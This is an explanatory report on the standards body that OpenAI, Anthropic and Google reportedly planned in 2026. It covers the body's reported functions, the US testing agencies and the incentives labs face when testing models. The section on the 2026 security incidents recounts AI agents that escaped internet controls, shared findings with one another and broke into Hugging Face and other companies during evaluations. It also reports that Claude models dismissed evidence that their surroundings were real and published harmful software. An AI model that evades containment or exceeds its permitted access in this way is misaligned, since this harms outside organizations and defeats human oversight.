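# The AI safety standards body planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

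## Why AI companies began to discuss common safety rules

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is the tentative name of a planned organization that would set common safety standards for the most capable AI models. OpenAI said on September 15, 2026 that it was working on a standards body with two of its main competitors, Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The name comes from later press coverage, including Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

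Before AI companies began to discuss common safety rules, each largely decided for itself when a model was safe enough to release. This practice came under pressure in the summer of 2026, when several companies admitted that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during security tests.

### How a lab decided on a release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that develops such models. People disagree about which companies qualify, but almost everyone includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), and most include Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

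Before releasing a model, a lab runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or how it behaves. Some resemble written exams, while others give the model a task. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, testers hide a piece of information on a machine and ask the model to break in and retrieve it. Labs often switch off the usual safeguards for these security tests to measure what the underlying model can do. This is safe only if the test environment is properly contained, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

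What a lab does with the results depends on its own safety policy. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Most of the policies work in roughly the same way. The company names a dangerous capability, such as significantly helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. The company promises that if a model has the capability, it will put safeguards in place before release, such as stronger protection against theft of the model or limits on what users can get from it.

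Nine of the twelve policies set thresholds of this kind, nine contained conditions for holding back a release, and eight contained conditions for stopping development. OpenAI's policy had two levels. A model that reached "High" needed safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development. Several companies have revised their policies since METR's count.

The company that would lose money from a delay also chooses the threshold and interprets the results, which is an obvious weakness. California's Senate Bill 53 has made part of this practice mandatory by requiring large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. However, the passage on thresholds that METR quotes requires a developer to describe the thresholds it uses but doesn't specify what they should be.

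Competition also discourages labs from pausing alone, because a lab that does may lose customers and researchers to labs that carry on. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its grades, none higher than a C+, are the judgments of a seven-person panel, so readers may discount them more easily than the changes to the pledges. If every lab will pause only when the others do, none will pause first, a problem that a common rule might solve.

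Outsiders test the models too. In the United States the main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the department's standards agency. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. Developers give CAISI access voluntarily. They may provide versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed, and CAISI can also assess models after release.

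In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) referred to CAISI as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The request raised concerns about the center's independence.

Labs also hire private testing companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI "rely entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, because CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also test AI systems. But a government tester without legal powers still depends on the lab for access.

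### Standards bodies, self-regulators and regulators

Press coverage has called the planned organization both a standards body and a self-regulatory body. These differ from each other and from a government regulator.

A standards body writes common technical rules. In AI, these might specify how to test a model's hacking ability or how to seal off the computers used for the test. The rules are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

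A self-regulatory organization writes rules and enforces them on its members, often under the supervision of a government agency. The most common example in this debate is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms and answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. A government regulator gets its authority from a statute, so companies cannot opt out.

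If a lab releases a model without running a required test, a standards body can declare that the lab has not met the standard. A self-regulatory organization can fine the lab or expel it. A regulator with the legal authority can order the model off the market, even if the lab never agreed to the rules. The Straits Times reported that the three companies' idea came from a proposal for a body modeled on FINRA. That does not settle whether the new body would have FINRA's powers or be overseen by an agency.

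### The security incidents of 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction.) Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible.

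OpenAI had been running a very hard cybersecurity evaluation with safeguards reduced. On 198 of its 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. Agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet, shared what they found with one another, and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later called the episode a "warning shot." It also disclosed that in late May one of the company's teams had noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp the significance of that activity, and the evaluations resumed.

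The model behind the intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Pre-deployment testing evaluates a model before it reaches users, so a common rule that applied only at the point of release would not have covered this prototype.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations, and in September it disclosed a fourth. The four cases involved four models and seven runs. In each, the model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Neither of the first two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed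 the activity.

Anthropic's explanation changed between the two reports. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed that their targets were part of the exercise. By September, after a longer analysis, it concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said, and that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehavior this severe.

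To its credit, Anthropic published the correction itself and agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. But the episode raises doubts about relying on companies to assess themselves, because Anthropic had the best access to the evidence and its first account was still too generous.

Meta and Google had similar cases. Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that configuration errors caused the Meta and Anthropic incidents, while OpenAI's agents found their own way out. Meta's spokesperson blamed a mistake by Irregular, an outside testing company, in a statement to CNN quoted by Willison (2026). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular, according to Kerns's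 *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026). TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the public learned of that case from The Wall Street Journal, months after it happened.

Irregular was also Anthropic's partner, so three competing labs had trouble in test environments from the same supplier. Each disclosed its problems on its own schedule. Shared requirements for sealing off tests and reporting failures could plausibly have helped with both the test failures and the uncoordinated disclosures. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for such requirements as federal rules in an August 7 letter to Meta.

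### Resignations and the call for a slowdown

Pressure also came from inside the labs. In the week before OpenAI's announcement, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives." On September 14 Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, wrote that AI might kill everyone and that time to prevent this might be running out. The Straits Times linked both departures to concern about the industry's risks. Two resignations are weak evidence of how dangerous the models are or how many colleagues agree. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that such predictions had no basis in science, and President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes."

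Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development on September 12, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. The three companies had already been discussing a standards body before Amodei spoke, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had made his proposal in July.

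### What US law required

No general federal statute required a lab to test a frontier model before releasing it, and none appears to have passed by early December 2026. A House committee did advance a bill in June to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

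The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 23, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an example when they introduced the bill. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, however, the bill's reporting duty would apply only to events outside structured testing, which seems to exclude incidents like the intrusion.

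In August, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). A month later, the text was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

None of this left the government powerless. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to order the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. Officials could stop a model, then, even though no federal statute told its developer which tests to run first. (In the European Union, the AI Act already places duties on developers of general-purpose models.)

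### Main events, July to December 2026

- July: Hassabis proposes a US organization to test the most powerful models before release.
- July 16: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion into its systems.
- July 21: OpenAI says that its models were responsible.
- July 30: Anthropic discloses three incidents.
- August 4: The press reports that the White House has finalized its voluntary testing framework.
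- August 5: Meta confirms that one of its models hacked another company.
- August 26: OpenAI publishes its full incident report.
- September 9: Anthropic discloses a fourth incident.
- September 12: Amodei calls for a slowdown in AI development.
- September 13: The Information reports the three companies' talks, and the head of the AI company Cohere accuses the dominant US labs of forming a "cartel."
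- September 15: OpenAI says publicly that it is working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google.
- By September 21: Google confirms that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May.
- September 24: The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports a plan to proceed without government oversight.
- September 29: President Trump and technology executives sign a voluntary White House accord.
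- October 7: Senator Cantwell publishes her principles for AI legislation.
- November 8: The Associated Press reports that CAISI staff are answering informally to the White House.
- End of December, or early 2027: The companies hope to launch the new body, according to The Information.

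## What the three companies have planned and what exists so far

In early December 2026, SAFA was still a plan. None of the three companies appears to have announced its launch or published a charter, a list of members or a common testing protocol. They hoped to launch it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### What is on the record

The firmest evidence is OpenAI's public statement of September 15. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told a briefing in Washington that the collaboration with Anthropic and Google had been active for several weeks, as Kitson reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026). Nobody seems to have published a signed agreement, despite that headline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in favor of industry coordination at a conference the same day. eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount*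 (2026) covers both the statement and Altman's remarks but gives no name, launch date or list of functions for the new body.

Those details came nine days later, in a September 24 report by The Information that relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. The fullest retelling is a Chinese article by Li Jia (李佳) for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Stan gives a shorter version in English and notes that her outlet had not independently verified the report. These accounts agree, but they are all based on the same story, so their agreement does little to confirm it.

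### The version with government participation

Representatives of the three companies had met regularly as a working group since July, according to Sina (新浪网), in *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), and at first they sought a public-private arrangement under federal supervision rather than a body of their own. Hassabis had proposed something similar on July 14. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his proposal as an industry-funded, federally overseen body whose reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling a model.

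For a few weeks the government seemed likely to agree. On July 20, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the industry and the administration "could soon converge on a FINRA-style regulator."

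The administration drafted an executive order. Two people who had seen a draft said it called for a self-regulatory organization for companies that make state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) describes the proposed organization as a public-private one that would supervise the release of AI models. The two descriptions are compatible, but "supervise" could mean anything from receiving test results to holding back a launch. The draft does not appear to be public, so it is unclear which meaning was intended.

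By late August the draft had stalled. It is separate from the order President Trump signed in June, which created no self-regulatory organization. The June order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron explained in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). It was voluntary and gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

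Accounts of why the draft stalled emphasize different causes. Li blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Stan reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration, and Sina adds that the AI industry had not reached a consensus and that the government's priorities had shifted. These explanations are compatible. Huang is an informal adviser to Trump, according to eNCA, so his objections could well have weakened support inside the White House. But there is little public evidence of which cause mattered most.

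The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved, according to Li. Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November elections, and the White House was not pushing new AI rules. Given the White House's instruction, the September plan to proceed without government oversight might be a first stage, with a government role added later, although no report describes a commitment to add one.

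OpenAI was still asking governments to act. Stan recounts that Altman spoke at the United Nations Security Council on September 23, the day before The Information's report, and called for national and international standards for frontier AI.

As reported in September, SAFA would be run by the industry, like FINRA, but no government agency would supervise it, which would change the design considerably.

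### The four reported functions

Li lists four functions for SAFA:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- writing rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- defining how labs should carry out safety promises they have already made voluntarily
- setting up a system to certify independent auditors

Stan mentions all of these except the third. Sina reports that the body would focus on concrete testing and auditing systems rather than general ethical principles. No account gives the text of a rule, so the following description of what a lab would have to do is partly inferred from current practice.

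#### Outside testing before release

"Supporting" outside tests could mean writing a shared method, finding testers, paying for them or requiring labs to use them. At a minimum, a lab would have to give outside testers access to an unreleased model, perhaps with its safeguards reduced, and enough time to study it.

A shared method would have to settle many details, because the same model can get very different results under different conditions. If one lab gives its model ten attempts at each hacking task and another lab allows a hundred, the second model may score higher without being more capable. Differences in the software tools or computing power available to a model cause the same problem.

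OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an outside assessment should disclose, including the system tested, the tools it could use, the software that ran the test, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. A SAFA protocol could plausibly start from a list like this. But labs' scores would be directly comparable only if the tests were run under the same conditions, which is a stricter requirement than disclosing those conditions.

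#### Incident reports

A reporting rule needs a definition of an incident, a deadline and a recipient, but none of these details has been reported. The recipient could be SAFA, the other labs, a government agency, the organization harmed or the public. The choice matters because labs that reported only to one another could learn from accidents that the public never heard about.

The cases from the summer of 2026 show why it also matters when a reporting deadline starts. If a rule had given labs 72 hours from when staff first noticed unauthorized activity, OpenAI would have had to file a report by about the beginning of June, before the intrusion became public, because one of its teams noticed such activity in late May. If the 72 hours had started only when the company confirmed that a model had entered another organization's systems, the report might not have come until July.

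Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing old evaluation runs, so a reporting deadline counted from each incident would have passed before anyone at the company knew about it. A workable rule would probably need to require labs to look for incidents as well as report the ones they happen to find.

Altman has endorsed the general idea. On September 15 he said, "Accidents with any new technology are unavoidable," and called for a culture of "transparent reporting," according to eNCA, but these remarks do not commit him to a deadline.

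#### Turning promises into defined practice

A lab's promise to add safeguards before it releases a dangerous model leaves open which test shows that the model has a dangerous capability, what score counts and how good the safeguards must be. A defined practice would answer these questions in advance. For example, it might require that the safeguards hold up while a team of outside specialists tries for a set number of hours to get around them.

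Li does not report which promises the working group has in mind, or whether SAFA would hold each lab to its own policy or write one rule for all. If SAFA held each lab only to its current policy, a lab that had weakened an earlier pledge, as several have, would face a weaker rule. A single rule would avoid this, but the companies would have to agree on how strict it should be.

#### Qualifications for auditors

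A tester measures what a model can do, while an auditor checks whether the lab followed its rules. The auditor might ask for test records, interview staff and compare the safeguards a lab described with the ones it installed. Under the reported plan, SAFA would certify auditing organizations and individual auditors. A lab would presumably have to choose from these certified auditors and give them access to its records.

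Independence is a harder qualification to define than competence, because an auditor that a lab chooses and pays has a reason to please the lab. SAFA could limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, or assign auditors itself, but there is no report that it plans to do either.

It is also unclear whether certification would cover companies that run tests. Irregular was the outside partner in test incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta, and a scheme that covered only auditors would not have set requirements for Irregular's test environments.

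### One model from the end of training to release

If a member lab finished training a model in March 2027 and wanted to release it in May, the reported plan would work roughly as follows.

1. The lab finds out whether the model needs an evaluation. Reported: SAFA would write the standards and benchmarks for deciding this. Undecided: where the line falls, and who applies it to a particular model.
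2. The lab runs its own tests. This is current practice, and no report suggests that SAFA would end it. Undecided: whether SAFA would prescribe any of the tests.
3. During a hacking test, the model gets onto the internet and enters another company's server. Reported: SAFA would have rules for reporting incidents. Undecided: the deadline, the recipient and whether the lab must stop testing while it investigates.
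4. An outside organization tests the model. Reported: SAFA would support this. Undecided: whether the test is compulsory, how long it lasts and whether CAISI, a private company or SAFA itself carries it out.
5. The tests show that the model could give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Reported: SAFA would define how the lab must carry out its earlier promise to add safeguards. Undecided: what level of capability triggers the promise, and what safeguards are enough.
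6. An auditor checks the lab's work. Reported: SAFA would set the auditor's qualifications. Undecided: whether the audit has to come before the release, who pays for it and whether anyone outside the lab sees the findings.
7. The lab releases the model. Undecided: whether SAFA could delay the release or penalize the lab for going ahead against the auditor's advice.

The last step matters most to the public but is the least developed part of the plan. Nothing reported so far would stop a lab from releasing a model after going through the first six steps and receiving a bad audit.

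The steps also begin only when training ends. Of the four functions, incident reporting looks most likely to apply to a research prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion, but SAFA would have to write the rule to cover models not meant for release.

### The division of work with CAISI

By September, the working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Li describes the planned body as stronger than existing industry groups and able to take part directly in testing, but reports later in the same article that members were still debating this. The later statement is more specific and probably more reliable.

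CAISI already does some of this work. Some members of the working group thought its current resources might be too small for increasingly complicated tests of frontier models, and some wanted to add tests to those CAISI runs. Nobody had settled how the two organizations would divide the work or avoid duplicating it.

They could divide the work in several ways. SAFA could write the methods and leave the testing to CAISI and private companies. This would be relatively cheap, but it would not solve the shortage of testers that worries some members. Or CAISI could keep the national security tests while SAFA took on others, such as tests of whether a model deceives its users. This would reduce duplication, although some abilities, such as hacking, matter to both national security and ordinary businesses.

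SAFA could also build a full testing operation of its own, which would need expert staff, a great deal of computing power and access to companies' unreleased models. That access is sensitive because an unreleased model is among a lab's most valuable secrets, and the other members of SAFA would be the lab's competitors. The companies would have to be confident that nothing leaked from one to another.

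The two testers could also reach conflicting results. If CAISI found that a model could break into a well-defended network and SAFA found that it could not, the lab would be tempted to cite SAFA's finding. Since labs give CAISI access voluntarily, a lab might even decide that a SAFA test was enough and stop cooperating with the government. An agreement requiring the two bodies to share their methods and results could prevent this.

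In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI calls for a stronger CAISI that would evaluate frontier systems and support independent assessors. It also credits tests by CAISI and the British AI Security Institute with concrete improvements to its own systems. This position fits best with a SAFA that adds to CAISI's work, but it is not conclusive, because a company can support a government office and still prefer an industry body for the tests that affect its release dates.

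### Members, money and penalties

#### Who would be covered

The working group did not expect Meta or many developers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) to be part of the first round of evaluations, according to Li. Such developers could come under SAFA's standards later if their models crossed a capability threshold. The membership rules were still undecided.

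It is hard to see how the later part would work. A voluntary body can bind only the companies that join it. If Meta's next model crossed the threshold and Meta declined to join, SAFA could publicly criticize Meta but could not make it run a test. The standards would affect Meta only if a government required them, or if customers or insurers refused to deal with companies that ignored them. Zuckerberg's opposition to the government version makes it doubtful that Meta would volunteer, even though Meta had one of the security incidents that were the original argument for common rules.

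Some people in the industry worry that SAFA would become a barrier to competitors. According to Li, they fear that developers of open models in particular would have little part in writing the standards. Sina cites earlier warnings from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, that high fixed costs and scarce computing power already make it difficult for companies to enter the AI market. Compliance costs could add to the difficulty for smaller labs.

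Leaving smaller developers out of the first round would spare them these costs for a while. But the three large companies could then write the rules before smaller developers join, and a small lab could first face those rules just as its model becomes good enough to compete.

#### Who would pay

No budget has been reported. In July, Hassabis wrote that funding for the body he proposed would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry," because the body would need to attract excellent staff and pay for large-scale testing. His proposal included federal oversight, but testing would cost a similar amount without it.

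How much money SAFA needs depends on whether it runs tests. A small office could write reporting rules and certify auditors. A testing laboratory would cost far more and depend more heavily on its largest contributors. For comparison, the AI Safety Fund set up alongside the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 was worth a little over $10 million, according to Sina.

#### What would happen to a lab that broke the rules

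Stan reports that SAFA's enforcement powers have not been set out. Without a statute, SAFA could probably fine its members only under a contract they had signed, and a lab facing a heavy fine might leave. Expulsion would hurt a lab only if membership were valuable, for example because large customers required it.

Enforcement and testing would also most clearly distinguish SAFA from the existing industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The forum says its mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, advance research, and help share information. SAFA's work on common standards would overlap with the first. According to Li, one person who had worked with the forum doubted that another organization would necessarily solve the problem, and said companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions in response to public concern. Certified auditors and binding incident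 rules would partly answer that criticism, if SAFA gets them.

### The names considered for leadership

In September, the working group was discussing possible candidates for chief executive, chair and science adviser. Some had not been formally approached, and The Information's sources could not say whether all of them were still being actively considered.

The best-documented candidate for chief executive is Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz who advised the Trump White House on AI from January 2025 to June 2026. Sina reports that the three companies had approached him about the job. When his departure from the White House became public, he was planning to start an outside institution focused on AI policy, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026). No report connects that institution with SAFA.

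Li also names Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture investor. The list includes people who served under Republican and Democratic presidents, which may mean the working group wanted someone who could deal with future administrations as well as the current one.

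The two possible science advisers have more technical backgrounds. Beth Barnes founded and leads METR. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Both know the subject well, but both would have conflicts of interest that SAFA would have to manage. METR might want SAFA's certification or compete for testing work under its rules. Christiano would have ties to one of the companies SAFA is supposed to hold to a standard, and to the government office it would have to divide the work with.

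### The Appia Foundation

OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, a standards organization separate from SAFA. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit best known for supporting open-source software, hosts Appia. OpenAI describes Appia's task as turning international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria that an outside assessor can check.

Appia covers much more than frontier models. For example, a hospital might buy a scheduling assistant that one company built using a second company's model, which runs in a third company's data center. If the assistant, model and data center have each been assessed under different criteria, the hospital will struggle to combine the results. Appia aims to make such evidence reusable across companies and countries, so that the assistant's maker could rely on an existing assessment of the model instead of starting again.

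SAFA, by contrast, would deal with the developers of the most capable models, and its reported functions include incident reporting and the labs' own safety promises. Their work would overlap in outside assessment. An auditor certified by SAFA could in principle use criteria written by Appia, which would save both organizations some work. If the two organizations developed separately, a frontier lab might have to satisfy two sets of criteria for the same model. OpenAI's account of Appia mentions CAISI, the Frontier Model Forum and several other standards groups, but not SAFA.

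## The case for a body run by the industry

None of the three companies appears to have published an argument for SAFA by name. But their leaders argued publicly for common standards from July onward, and a supporter of SAFA would make many of the same points. The leaders usually defended a slightly different arrangement, with a larger role for government than in the plan reported in September.

### Hassabis's proposal

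Hassabis published his proposal on July 14, after months of briefing the Trump administration, the heads of other labs and European officials. He hoped the new body would be operating "before year-end," according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis argues that a commercial and geopolitical race is advancing AI faster than researchers can understand it. He believes researchers can solve the technical problems, but only if they have enough time. He therefore proposes a US standards body modeled on FINRA, with a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

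The body would choose benchmarks (standard tests with comparable scores) and set thresholds on them. Any model above the thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from and whether it was open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Developers would share frontier models with the body for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other high-risk areas, and could also look for agents that try to get around their safeguards or show signs of deception.

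Labs would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the situation became serious enough.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman, Block's Jack Dorsey and Box's Aaron Levie endorsed the idea, according to Fortune (2026). Altman called it "thoughtful." But they were responding to a proposal for a body with federal oversight and, eventually, legal force. They might view SAFA differently, since it would have neither under the plan reported in September.

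### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Two months later, Amodei (2026) asked for more than standards, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, known as recursive self-improvement.

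Amodei's other reason was the Hugging Face intrusion. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought this could happen within 6 to 12 months, though that timeline is his personal judgment.

Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models are far more informative, he argues, and an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

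1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress."
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

SAFA would cover the first half of step 2, and its certified auditors might help with step 1.

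Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk posted, "Dario is right." The Straits Times reported that Hassabis also supported the call. Three days after the essay, Lehane made OpenAI's statement about the planned standards body.

Many of the labs' employees had already asked for something similar. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* of July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece 2026). Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed it and that the company endorsed it. However, the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for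 pacing AI, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* explains. The letter is good evidence that people inside the labs want coordination, but it doesn't show that they want the labs to run it.

### Altman at the United Nations

Altman made the international case in a speech to the UN Security Council on September 23. He said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1% (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He also said that companies should not train a model unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control. Like Amodei, he urged great caution about recursive self-improvement, according to 凤凰网's Chinese account of the speech, *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026).

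He proposed common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and maintaining human oversight. These would let countries compare evidence and check that others were complying. He also wanted rapid incident reporting and secure channels between governments, technical experts and infrastructure operators. Two days earlier, OpenAI had called for common measurements and reporting in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, and had argued that the United States should lead.

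Altman also told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone." That statement is hard to reconcile with a body that three American companies would set up and run by themselves.

### Where the supporters disagree

According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), the three men wanted different kinds of government involvement in July. Amodei favored a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a release. Hassabis wanted the FINRA model, and Altman wanted a U.S.-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The plan reported in September gives government a smaller role than any of these proposals.

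They also differ on whether to slow AI development or only set standards for it. A testing standard might delay a release by a few weeks, but a lab that tested quickly could meet it and keep developing at full speed. Amodei wants a slowdown as well as standards, while Hassabis treats a slowdown as a fallback. Altman agrees with pacing development and told the UN that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. None of SAFA's reported functions would limit the speed of development.

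The third disagreement is about antitrust law. Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver so competitors could discuss safety without creating a legal problem. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and Lehane's statement suggests that it had not waited. Hassabis does not discuss the question in his proposal.

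Amodei and Altman may disagree less than it seems. Amodei described only "some forms of coordination" as legally difficult, and competitors are more likely to face legal trouble for agreeing on how fast to improve their products than for agreeing on how to seal off a test computer. Still, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have used statements by both men in a lawsuit that accuses their companies of agreeing to slow AI.

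### Competition punishes a lab that tests alone

The supporters' most important argument is that competition puts careful labs at a disadvantage. Amodei warns of a "race to the bottom," and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing and shared information could reduce the danger. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman similarly wrote in late November that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind.

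A simple game with two labs shows the problem. Each lab has a new model and must choose whether to test it fully or release it immediately. The numbers are illustrative, and a higher number means a better result for the lab.

| | Lab B tests fully | Lab B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests fully** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A releases at once** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

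If Lab B tests fully, Lab A gets 3 by also testing fully and 4 by releasing at once, because it then has the new market to itself for a while. If Lab B releases at once, Lab A gets 0 by testing and 1 by releasing. Lab A therefore does better by releasing at once, whatever Lab B does, and the same is true of Lab B. Both release at once and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had tested.

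A standards body could change this by penalizing labs that skip the tests. With a penalty of 2, a lab that skips them gets 2 instead of 4 if its rival tests, and −1 instead of 1 if its rival also skips them. A lab that tests gets 3 or 0 in those cases, so testing is now the better choice whatever its rival does. Any penalty above 1 works, because a lab gains exactly 1 by skipping the tests.

#### A rival outside the body

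But a voluntary body can penalize only its members. If Lab A joins and Lab B stays out, Lab A tests to avoid the penalty and gets 0, while Lab B releases at once and gets 4. Lab A would be better off leaving the body and releasing its own model at once, which would give it 1.

The choice of whether to join has the same payoffs as the original choice of whether to test. The labs get 3 each if both join and 1 each if neither does. If only one joins, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. A voluntary body would have to reduce a lab's payoff from staying out by more than 1, or it would only move the problem from testing to membership.

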